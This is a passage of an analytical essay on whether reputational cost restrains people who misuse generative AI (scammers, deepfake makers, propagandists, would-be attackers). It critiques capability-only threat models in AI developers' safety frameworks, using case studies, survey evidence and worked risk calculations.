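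Covert operators therefore have to choose between accounts they can easily replace, which tend to have no audience, and accounts with followers and a long history, which are worth protecting.

### What AI does to the price of a new identity

Generative AI weakens that trade-off because it can supply much of what makes a persona look established, including a face and months of ordinary posts. Musser estimates that a human-written post costs 36 cents and a usable AI draft costs 9 cents, so a history of 200 harmless posts costs $72 by hand and $18 with AI. A forum that treats 200 posts as a sign of good faith would have to require 800 to keep the operator's cost at $72, and honest newcomers would have to write four times as many posts themselves. If the example is at all realistic, AI raises the social cost that Friedman and Resnick described.

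Software cannot make an account older, but operators can buy old accounts, as the people behind the page Kenya Watchtower apparently did. They can also borrow credibility, as the Iranian operation with the seven invented journalists did from every outlet that published them. An editor who discovers a fake journalist can stop publishing it, but the operators need only a new name and new sample articles to replace it. Checks on phone numbers or identity documents would make replacement harder, but they would also burden dissidents and people with stigmatised illnesses, who have good reasons to hide their identities.

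### Why a scammer has no name to protect

A scammer who clones a voice does not need to build a persona. The scammer can pretend to be the victim's grandson and use the trust that the real grandson has earned over a lifetime. If the victim sees through the call, the scammer loses no reputation, and neither does the grandson.

A dishonest shop can lose customers who hear how it treated earlier ones, but a phone scammer needs only one payment from each victim and can call the next from another number. Publicity about voice cloning may still reduce the scammer's gain, because people who have heard of it are more likely to hang up and call the relative being impersonated, but it does not increase the scammer's own losses.

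Scammers probably do care what the people who move their money or sell them stolen phone numbers think of them, because those people have to trust them to pay. But these associates already know what the business is, so they have no reason to leave it when a scammer deceives an elderly stranger. Restraint has to come from the police, banks and phone companies, who can trace payments and block calls whether or not scammers feel ashamed.

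### People who make sexual deepfakes

People who make sexual deepfakes often know their victims, so they can't always escape the consequences by taking a new identity. A boy who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate still has to go to school with the same people. Fear of exposure should be more likely to restrain him than to restrain a phone scammer.

In a survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States by Umbach and colleagues, 3.2% admitted making, sharing or threatening to share a sexual deepfake without consent (Hedrih, 2026, *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*). They most often targeted current or former sexual partners. The figures were far higher in a Spanish survey of 1,210 people aged 16 to 29, where 11.8% said they had made fake sexual content of someone close to them and 12.6% said they had shared some (G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido,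 2026, *AI altered explicit imagery abuse*). The Spanish sample was much younger, and its question covered content made with "AI or similar" technologies. Careless answers in online surveys can also inflate the figure for a rare behaviour, while shame can lower it.

The evidence for teenagers is less direct. Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* describes a survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17. Nearly one in five had made sexualised AI imagery or knew someone who had. The share who had made it themselves may be much smaller, because a whole year group may know about the same boy.

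Many people who made the images seem to have expected approval. In the three-country survey, makers most often said they were experimenting with the technology or showing off, and people show off to those they expect to impress. People who shared the images most often called it fun or a joke. But 26% of sharers and 22% of makers wanted to destroy the target's reputation, so some people tried to disgrace others while fearing little disgrace themselves.

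For *Sexualized deepfake abuse*, Flynn et al. (2025) interviewed 10 perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia and examined how the perpetrators justified and minimised their actions. According to G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido, the interviews also showed that men may take part under pressure from other men, partly to avoid becoming targets themselves. In such a group, refusing can damage a man's standing more than joining in.

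The Spanish survey did not measure whether makers expected their friends to disapprove, but its results suggest that fear of exposure may also fail because some people don't consider the risk. When people who had committed some form of digital sexual abuse were asked about their motives, their answers differed partly in how much they had thought about the consequences. People with only compulsory schooling were about twice as likely to have made such images as those who had gone one stage further (15% against 7%), and the researchers suggest that education makes people more aware of the legal and social consequences.

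The wider public mostly disapproves. In a survey of 1,700 people in England and Wales, described in Science & Technology in Policing's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes*, 92% agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful. Yet about a quarter thought it acceptable to make, view, share or sell them without consent, or felt neutral about it. Younger men were more likely to hold these views, and they may well be the friends whose opinion a young male maker cares about. Only 14% of respondents knew the current law, under which making such images can bring up to two years in prison.

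In *‘It’s still abuse’*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) found that people's judgements also depended on who the target was and how someone used the image. Someone who keeps a fake image to himself may therefore expect milder disapproval than someone who posts it.

The best-known case of makers being identified is from Almendralejo in south-western Spain, where in September 2023 teenage boys used a Telegram bot to create fake nude images of dozens of girls from their school. A youth court sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation in July 2024. In similar Spanish cases, some of the boys were under 14 and so not criminally responsible. We can't tell from a legal penalty like probation whether the boys' friends thought any less of them.

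### Two people who could not hide

Steve Kramer and Dazhon Darien both used a cloned voice in January 2024, and both had careers under their own names. Neither held back.

Kramer, a political consultant with decades of campaign experience, paid a New Orleans magician $150 to produce a recording in President Biden's voice. The recording told thousands of New Hampshire voters to save their vote for November instead of voting in the primary two days later. Ramer (2024) reported in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* that Kramer had planned to keep quiet for about a month, but the magician went to NBC News first.

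Kramer then claimed credit for the calls. He said that he had wanted to warn the country about AI, that about $500 had bought $5 million worth of media coverage, and that he did not care whether he gained or lost business. If he meant it, his *L* was zero or negative, as it seems to be for the Social Design Agency. But he was under criminal investigation, which gave him a reason to describe himself as a whistleblower. According to the League of Women Voters, which sued him, the calls also displayed a phone number associated with a prominent figure in state politics, an odd choice if he wanted the public to know who was responsible.

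Darien was the athletic director of Pikesville High School near Baltimore. The principal, Eric Eiswert, had told him that the school might not renew his contract. Darien uploaded a recording of a private conversation to a voice-cloning website and produced a fake clip of Eiswert making racist and antisemitic remarks. *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) describes how police traced the clip to a Gmail account that had sent it to two teachers. Darien's lawyer told the court that he could not have anticipated criminal charges, which suggests that he thought he had almost no chance of being punished.

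| | Kramer | Darien |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal case over the fake | A jury acquitted him of all 22 charges in June 2025 | Four months in jail, April 2025, for disturbing school operations |
| Other legal consequences | $6 million federal fine; civil judgment with damages for three voters and a permanent ban on such calls | The principal's lawsuit, settled on undisclosed terms |
| Standing with employers | The Phillips campaign no longer employed him | His contract was already in doubt |

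The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). He said he would not pay, according to the Associated Press's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025), and he never appeared in the civil case. Harm to his reputation is harder to establish. Representative Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, had hired him to help get on the ballot in two states. Phillips's campaign confirmed that Kramer no longer worked for it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rival strategist admits to being behind fake Biden robocall* (2024), but that may only mean he had finished the job.

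In November 2026 a federal judge sentenced Darien to 20 years in prison for sexually exploiting eight boys, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026). The sentence was for separate crimes, so it should not count as a consequence of the fake recording.

Darien had less of a reputation to lose than people would expect from his job title. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, found at least 29 false claims on four of his job applications. He kept his name but invented much of his record, which is another way to replace an identity.

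Eiswert lost the most standing. The school system removed him as principal, and strangers threatened him. The judge was certain the recording was fake but said a "good section of the community" would always see Eiswert differently. He now runs a middle school.

### Sharing fake news under one's own name

Kramer and Darien are cases where restraint failed, but experiments can show it working. *Why do so few people share fake news?* (Altay, Hacquin and Mercier, 2020) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,656 participants. People trusted a media outlet or an individual less after it had shared fake news, even when the story suited their own politics. One fake story among real ones lowered trust more than one real story among fakes raised it. Most participants said they would want payment before sharing a fake story, especially if their reputation was at stake.

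The participants were describing a hypothetical choice, and they knew that the stories were fake. Even so, their answers are some of the most direct evidence that reputation restrains ordinary people. The answers also suggest why reputation fails to restrain people with disposable names. If one fake story does lasting damage to a name, someone who can easily get a new one has reason to do so rather than repair the old one.

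Wanting a good reputation can also encourage harmful behavior. *Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback* (Asako, Kamijo and colleagues, 2026) models people who pass on stories from sources that may be unreliable. The model predicts that people with bad sources learn from likes and negative comments to stop sharing. But it also predicts that fake news spreads more when people share to improve their reputation than when they care about accuracy. Some people share falsehoods to be admired, like the boys who show off a deepfake.

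### Judged for using AI at work

Colleagues may think less of people who use AI at work, even though most of these people deceive nobody. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. Participants who imagined using an AI tool at work expected others to see them as lazier and less competent than if they had used a conventional tool. Other participants did judge AI users more harshly. The penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the task, and managers who used AI themselves did not show this bias when hiring.

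The participants who expected harsh judgement also said they would be less willing to tell managers and colleagues about their use of AI, which suggests at least an intention to conceal it. The experiments did not measure how many people would stop using the tools.

Concealment has its own risk. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found across 13 experiments that people who disclosed their use of AI lost trust compared with people who said nothing. People lost even more trust when somebody else revealed it. Let *s* be the trust that a worker loses by owning up, *e* the larger loss if someone else reveals the use, and *h* the chance of that happening. Hiding it is the better choice when

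**h < s / e**

If being found out using AI loses twice as much trust as admitting it, a worker who cares only about trust will hide it unless the chance of discovery is above 50%. For a report that AI drafted and a person edited, the chance is probably far lower. Giving up the tool makes sense only if it saves less than the expected loss from hiding its use, which is small because discovery is unlikely. Disapproval should therefore lead to more hiding than restraint where AI use is hard to detect, and to restraint where it is obvious, as in a voice-over that sounds synthetic.

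If honest workers hide their use of AI, hiding it stops being a sign of bad intent. A manager who discovers an undisclosed AI draft can't tell whether its author meant to deceive anyone or only wanted to avoid looking lazy.

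## What this means for threat models built on capability alone

A schoolboy, a phone scammer and a political consultant can all make a convincing fake with the same software, but fear of exposure restrains them to very different degrees. An analyst who counts everyone able to misuse a model will include many people who never would. In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer set out the relationship for rival states:

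**Perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent**

Singer multiplied capability by intent, so by his formula a heavily armed state with no wish to attack poses little threat, as does a hostile state with no weapons. Alexander Wendt, another political scientist, similarly observed in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones.

Intent here covers both what an actor wants and what holds the actor back, including reputational cost. A consultant who would love to run a deepfake but expects donors to leave over it has little intent in this sense.

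### How an analyst builds a threat model

A threat model is a structured account of who might cause a harm, how, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contains one for known chemical and biological weapons. The actors are individuals or groups with modest resources who attempt mass murder, sometimes for reasons that are never known. AI could help them by raising novices to the level of experts. The harm could be comparable to a pandemic's. Anthropic notes that terrorists have rarely used such weapons and have caused limited casualties with them. It cites Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) for the view that AI could materially raise the likelihood of an attack, but adds that the methods for estimating this are still very uncertain.

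Anthropic has much better evidence about its models than about the people who might misuse them. In one trial, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with access to Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Everyone who used the model still made critical errors. The ratio of 2.5 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as its threshold for stronger safeguards, but the company applied them anyway because it could not rule out the need. The trial could not measure how many people would want to make such a plan, and Anthropic says it is uncertain about the characteristics and skills of potential attackers.

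A threat model based on capability alone treats anyone who could cause harm as someone who would try. Few analysts believe this, but many rules for deciding when an AI model needs safeguards work as if it were true.

### Thresholds set by what a model enables

AI developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. In biology, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold at meaningful help for novices trying to create known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI tests for this with a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate everything a determined adversary could extract. In this test, OpenAI therefore assumes that the adversary is determined.

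Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. The company considers a model below all these levels an acceptable risk. It looks at how often related events have happened only after a model reaches one of the levels, when it judges whether the model's safeguards are good enough.

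Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes potential attackers by their resources. One threshold concerns individuals or groups with basic technical training. Another concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, which Anthropic chose as a realistic model of an attacker. Neither description covers what might restrain these people from misusing AI.

Anthropic's policy does account for restraint when it discusses the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anthropic recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Actors bound by such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats. OpenAI also allows for restraint through what it calls "trust-based access", under which a developer can argue that a powerful model is safe to offer to particular users because they will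 not cause severe harm with it.

Capability alone can still trigger action. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was about to release. It relied on internal tests and expert assessments, and did not need evidence that anyone was planning an attack.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

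Until April 2025, OpenAI also tracked how persuasive its models were. Its recent models had reached "medium" risk in that category when OpenAI dropped it, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

OpenAI judged that persuasion did not fit its framework, which now covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It also argued that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as standards for tracing where content came from. It said it would deal with the rest through its rules against political campaigning and by investigating influence operations.

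The evidence on influence operations gives this decision some support. An operation's success depends heavily on whether it can get attention, and testing a model's eloquence reveals little about that. The operators of Dark Clark mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, which a much less persuasive model could have written.

Critics objected more to the loss of a commitment than to the reasoning. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unhappy that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", its name for risks it studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to that list in the same revision.

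Google DeepMind took the opposite approach five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model". This seems to apply more clearly to a chatbot that manipulates its users than to a propagandist who uses a model to write posts, because the people who read the posts never interact with the model.

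Google DeepMind (2026) later described the level as exploratory and reported experiments that measured how well a model manipulates people and its propensity to do so. The experiments do not measure how willing a person would be to misuse the model.

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in May 2026 with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU law. The framework lists influence operations and election interference among the systemic risks. It sets capability tiers for the other systemic risks but not for manipulation, which OpenAI prefers to address by monitoring use after release. Unlike a test before release, monitoring shows the company which users are willing to run propaganda. But OpenAI can monitor only its own service, so operators who use open-weight models escape its monitoring.

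### Estimating the number of attackers

Some researchers estimate risk directly instead of setting thresholds. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack with the same four factors:

**Risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success**

The first two factors can depend on willingness as well as capability. A capable group that fears exposure may attack less often, or may not belong in the count of actors at all. Murray and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and point out that a developer who never measures risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it.

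Their models suggested that the AI systems of the time increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and that no single factor explained most of the increase. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, and they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of actors and attempts, than about the chance of success. A probability cannot exceed one, which limits how far experts can disagree about it. Even so, the experts agreed least about the factors through which restraint would act. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

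They also estimated the effect of AI from scores on two tests of hacking ability. If a criminal group stopped caring what its associates thought, the scores would stay the same, and so would the estimated number of attackers until somebody revised it.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar calculation to compare ways of releasing a model. For each route to harm, it multiplies five quantities and then adds up the results:

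**Expected harm = sum of (s × q × N₀ × P × H)**

Here *s* is how exposed the route is under a given form of release, *q* is the extra volume of attacks that AI makes possible relative to the baseline, *N₀* is the baseline number of opportunities, *P* is the chance of success, and *H* is the harm per successful attack. Restraint could enter through *q*, because a capable person who holds back adds no attacks. But the paper sorts attackers into five tiers, from low-skill, high-volume criminals to operators at the level of a nation state, and a foreign ministry's hackers could share a tier with a mercenary crew that has very different things to lose.

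AI also changes who the attackers are. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, predicted that cheaper text would attract more propagandists of more kinds and give propaganda-for-hire firms an advantage. They considered it a critical unknown whether governments or industries would create norms against using AI for propaganda, and suggested that a coalition of states could penalize those who broke them. But such penalties may barely affect the newcomers. A freelancer with disposable accounts has no reputation to protect, unlike a ministry that answers to a cautious government.

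### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 actors could cause a disaster. Twenty of them are unrestrained, and each has a 1% chance of causing it in a given year. The other 980 are restrained, and each has a 0.001% chance. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the actors decide independently.

The chance that none of the 20 unrestrained actors causes a disaster in a given year is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818. For the 980 restrained actors, it is 0.99999⁹⁸⁰, or about 0.990. Multiplying the two gives 0.81, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 19% a year.

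| Assumption | Unrestrained | Restrained | Yearly chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 980 | 19% |
| Analyst ignores restraint | 1,000 | 0 | over 99.9% |
| AI makes 200 more restrained people capable | 20 | 1,180 | 19% |
| AI makes 200 more unrestrained people capable | 220 | 980 | 89% |

An analyst who ignores restraint greatly overstates the present risk. If 1,000 actors each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, there should be about ten disasters a year. If there have been none, either far fewer people are capable than the analyst thinks or most capable people are holding back.

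Using an average can underestimate risk just as badly. At the starting point, the average actor has about a 0.021% chance of causing a disaster. If AI makes 200 more people capable and the analyst assigns them that average, the estimated risk rises only from 19% to 22%. This estimate is close enough if the newcomers resemble the existing actors, but if all of them are unrestrained, the true risk is 89%.

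The example also shows that prevention would help most if aimed at the unrestrained actors. Even if public shaming made all 980 restrained actors safe, the yearly risk would fall by less than one percentage point. Taking the capability away from ten of the unrestrained actors would cut the risk to about 10%.

### The case for counting capability alone

Analysts can test what a model enables its users to do, but not what those users intend. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development, without asserting that any of the scientists meant harm. It argues that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users, because sophisticated users can make their work look legitimate. Even the people doing the work may not know its purpose. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands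 of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

Intent can also change faster than an analyst can revise an estimate. If a war removed the restraint of half of the 980 restrained actors, the yearly risk in the example would rise from 19% to over 99%. Such changes matter most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Even if nothing changed, a 19% yearly risk would compound to about 88% over ten years.

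One actor may be enough to cause the disaster, so small errors in judging who is restrained matter. If ten of the 980 supposedly restrained actors were unrestrained, the yearly risk would be about 27%. An analyst who made that mistake would have judged about 99% of the 980 correctly and still missed a good deal of the danger.

Another reason for caution is that a company that wants to release a model has a commercial incentive to believe its customers are restrained. Outsiders can check a capability test more easily than they can check that belief.

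### Replies to the case for capability alone

Capability is also an estimate. Anthropic found it hard to infer from test results how much a model would help someone with a months-long project, partly because experts disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people struggle to put into writing. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the importance of tacit knowledge, citing cases such as a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

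Companies can also move a capability threshold. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but said they do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but capability thresholds also leave room for judgement.

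Analysts can estimate how common restraint is without knowing people's intentions, and the incident in The Next Web's headline provides some rare evidence. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people who worked for Anthropic's contractors could use its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. When Anthropic discovered this, it had another model search the transcripts for dangerous requests. Staff then read the 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate safety testing, along with a random sample of the tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

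When researchers observe no cases among *n* people, a common rule of thumb puts the true rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 50,000 people, that is 0.006%. The calculation assumes that the review would have caught any serious attempt and that the workers resemble other users. Neither assumption is certain, because most of the conversations were short and the workers had jobs to lose. Among a million users, a rate of 0.006% would still mean 60 dangerous people, three times as many as the worked example starts with. Good evidence that ordinary people hold back therefore does not rule out a dangerous minority.

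Treating everyone as dangerous also has drawbacks. Anthropic warned that blocking every use connected with novel weapons could hold back beneficial life sciences research. It already relies on users' restraint in some cases. Its February report describes a large life sciences company that could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters, and a company like that has customers, licences and staff to lose. The contractors' screening was weaker, and The Next Web reports that many of the vendors could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers.

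Threat models should rely less on restraint when a decision cannot be reversed. A company that hosts its own model can ban a user it no longer trusts, although in one of Anthropic's biological cases a banned operator was back within days. Estimates of restraint can therefore help decide which users to vet or monitor. They are a poor reason to release model weights that would be dangerous in the hands of a few unrestrained people, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

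### Armed groups that need supporters

Concern for reputation is least likely to prevent mass killing, because the attacker may want the outcome that horrifies everyone else. Even so, some armed groups depend on supporters who could abandon them over such an attack.

In July 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led its branch in Iraq. US intelligence published the letter that October. Zawahiri called popular support among Muslims the movement's strongest weapon. He warned that ordinary Muslims would never accept scenes of hostages being slaughtered, suggested shooting captives instead, and questioned attacks on Shia civilians. Zarqawi's group called the letter a forgery. If the letter is genuine, a leader of al-Qaeda worried about the movement's reputation but still proposed killing captives, by a less offensive method.

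The warning did not restrain Zarqawi much. In November 2005 his group bombed three hotels in Amman and killed about 60 people, some of them guests at a wedding. Jordanians protested in the streets, and Zarqawi released a recording in which he denied that the wedding had been the target. He evidently cared about the public reaction, but that concern had not stopped the attack.

Supporters' objections can also weaken. In 2003 the Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd published a religious ruling that permitted the use of weapons of mass destruction against unbelievers. He presumably wrote it because some sympathisers had doubts. After his arrest, he retracted his views on Saudi television.

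### Attackers who want fame or never claim responsibility

Robert Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, warned that what one person considers a punishment "another may consider a reward". His example was Br'er Rabbit, the folk-tale character who begs not to be thrown into the brier patch where he feels at home. Anders Breivik made exposure part of his plan, emailing a manifesto to about a thousand addresses shortly before he killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011. For such a person, the loss that the home audience imposes (*L*) is negative, as it is for a contractor whose client likes publicity.

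Other attackers stay silent. Nobody claimed responsibility for the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence scientist, had sent them, but he killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him. If the FBI was right, *L* should have been large, because Ivins had a career and colleagues. A low estimate of *a*, the chance of being named, could have offset it.

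The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo denied releasing nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its leaders risked losing thousands of followers and had good reason to fear the police, so the denial does not show which worried them more.

We cannot tell from the rarity of such attacks whether people have been unable or unwilling to carry them out. In one hypothetical world, 1,000 capable but restrained actors each have a 0.001% yearly chance of causing a disaster. In another, 200 people would each have a 1% yearly chance if they had the means, but only one of them does. Both worlds have a yearly risk of about 1% and roughly a 60% chance of going 50 years without a disaster, so 50 years without one would not show which world we were in.

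If AI gave the means to 200 additional restrained people in the first world, the yearly risk would rise to about 1.2%. If it gave the means to everyone who lacked them in the second, the risk would rise to about 87%. A developer reassured by the historical record is assuming that the real world is close to the first one.

### How far evidence from influence operations carries over

Russian contractors have kept working through years of exposure, but the Kremlin may not be as indifferent to being exposed for a mass killing. Its officials see little wrong with lying to foreigners, but killing thousands of them could drive away partners that tolerate Russia's propaganda.

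Contagious disease could also make victims of an actor's home audience. A propagandist in Moscow can deceive people in Paris without harming the officials who pay for the work, but a pandemic could reach those officials and their families. An armed group that released a pathogen could kill its own supporters. Such actors would have reason to hold back even if nobody ever traced the release. Analysts should count this physical self-interest separately from reputation. Chemical weapons and cyberattacks are easier to confine to an enemy, so the lesson about distant victims applies better to them.

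Propagandists can also learn from experience. An operator who has had a dozen campaigns exposed without losing a client has good reason to ignore the next exposure. Someone planning a single attack has no such record and may badly overestimate or underestimate the chance of being caught. Attackers who expect to die will not face their supporters afterwards, although some care what people will say about them.

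The evidence on intermediaries seems to be the most applicable to more serious attacks. Under the leaked plan to desecrate a statue of Charles de Gaulle, the vandals would not know they were working for Russia. A state that wanted to deny involvement in a more serious attack could similarly deceive the people who carried it out, and exposing them would do the state little harm.

A few unrestrained propagandists add little to the propaganda already in circulation, so typical behaviour is a reasonable guide to the total harm from influence operations. But nearly all the risk of mass killing may come from a handful of people, and studies of how voters, advertisers or teenagers usually respond to disapproval are a very poor guide to their behaviour.

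### Questions to ask of each actor

An analyst can work through the formula for one actor at a time, and should treat an uncertain answer as a range.

1. **What would AI add?** Someone who could already cause the harm without AI belongs in the baseline. The people who matter most for a release decision are those who have the wish and lack only the means.
2. **Would anyone detect the misuse (*d*)?** The answer depends partly on whether the actor uses a hosted chatbot or runs a model privately, and the actor's own estimate is the one that counts.
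3. **Could anyone name the person or organisation responsible (*a*)?** The name of a country is not enough. The analyst should also check how cheaply the actor could replace the exposed identity.
4. **Would the home audience believe the accusation (*b*)?** Supporters may trust a denial from their own side more than evidence from a foreign government or an AI company.
5. **Would that audience disapprove?** Voters, clients, friends and fellow militants may excuse the conduct or admire it. The analyst needs evidence about these particular people, because the general public's disapproval may not matter to the actor.
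6. **What could they take away, and could the actor replace it (*L*)?** If publicity brings money, status or recruits, *L* is negative.
7. **What would the actor gain, and how much of it would survive exposure?** A correction can take back some of the benefit of a political fake. It cannot undo a killing.
8. **What else holds the actor back?** Fear of prison, retaliation, infection or technical failure can look like concern for reputation. If one of these is doing the work, more exposure will add little.
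9. **What could end the restraint, and how soon would anyone notice?** A lost election, a war, a new client or a private grievance can change the answers within days.
10. **Could the developer reverse its decision if these answers were wrong?** A company can close an account the same afternoon, but it cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.
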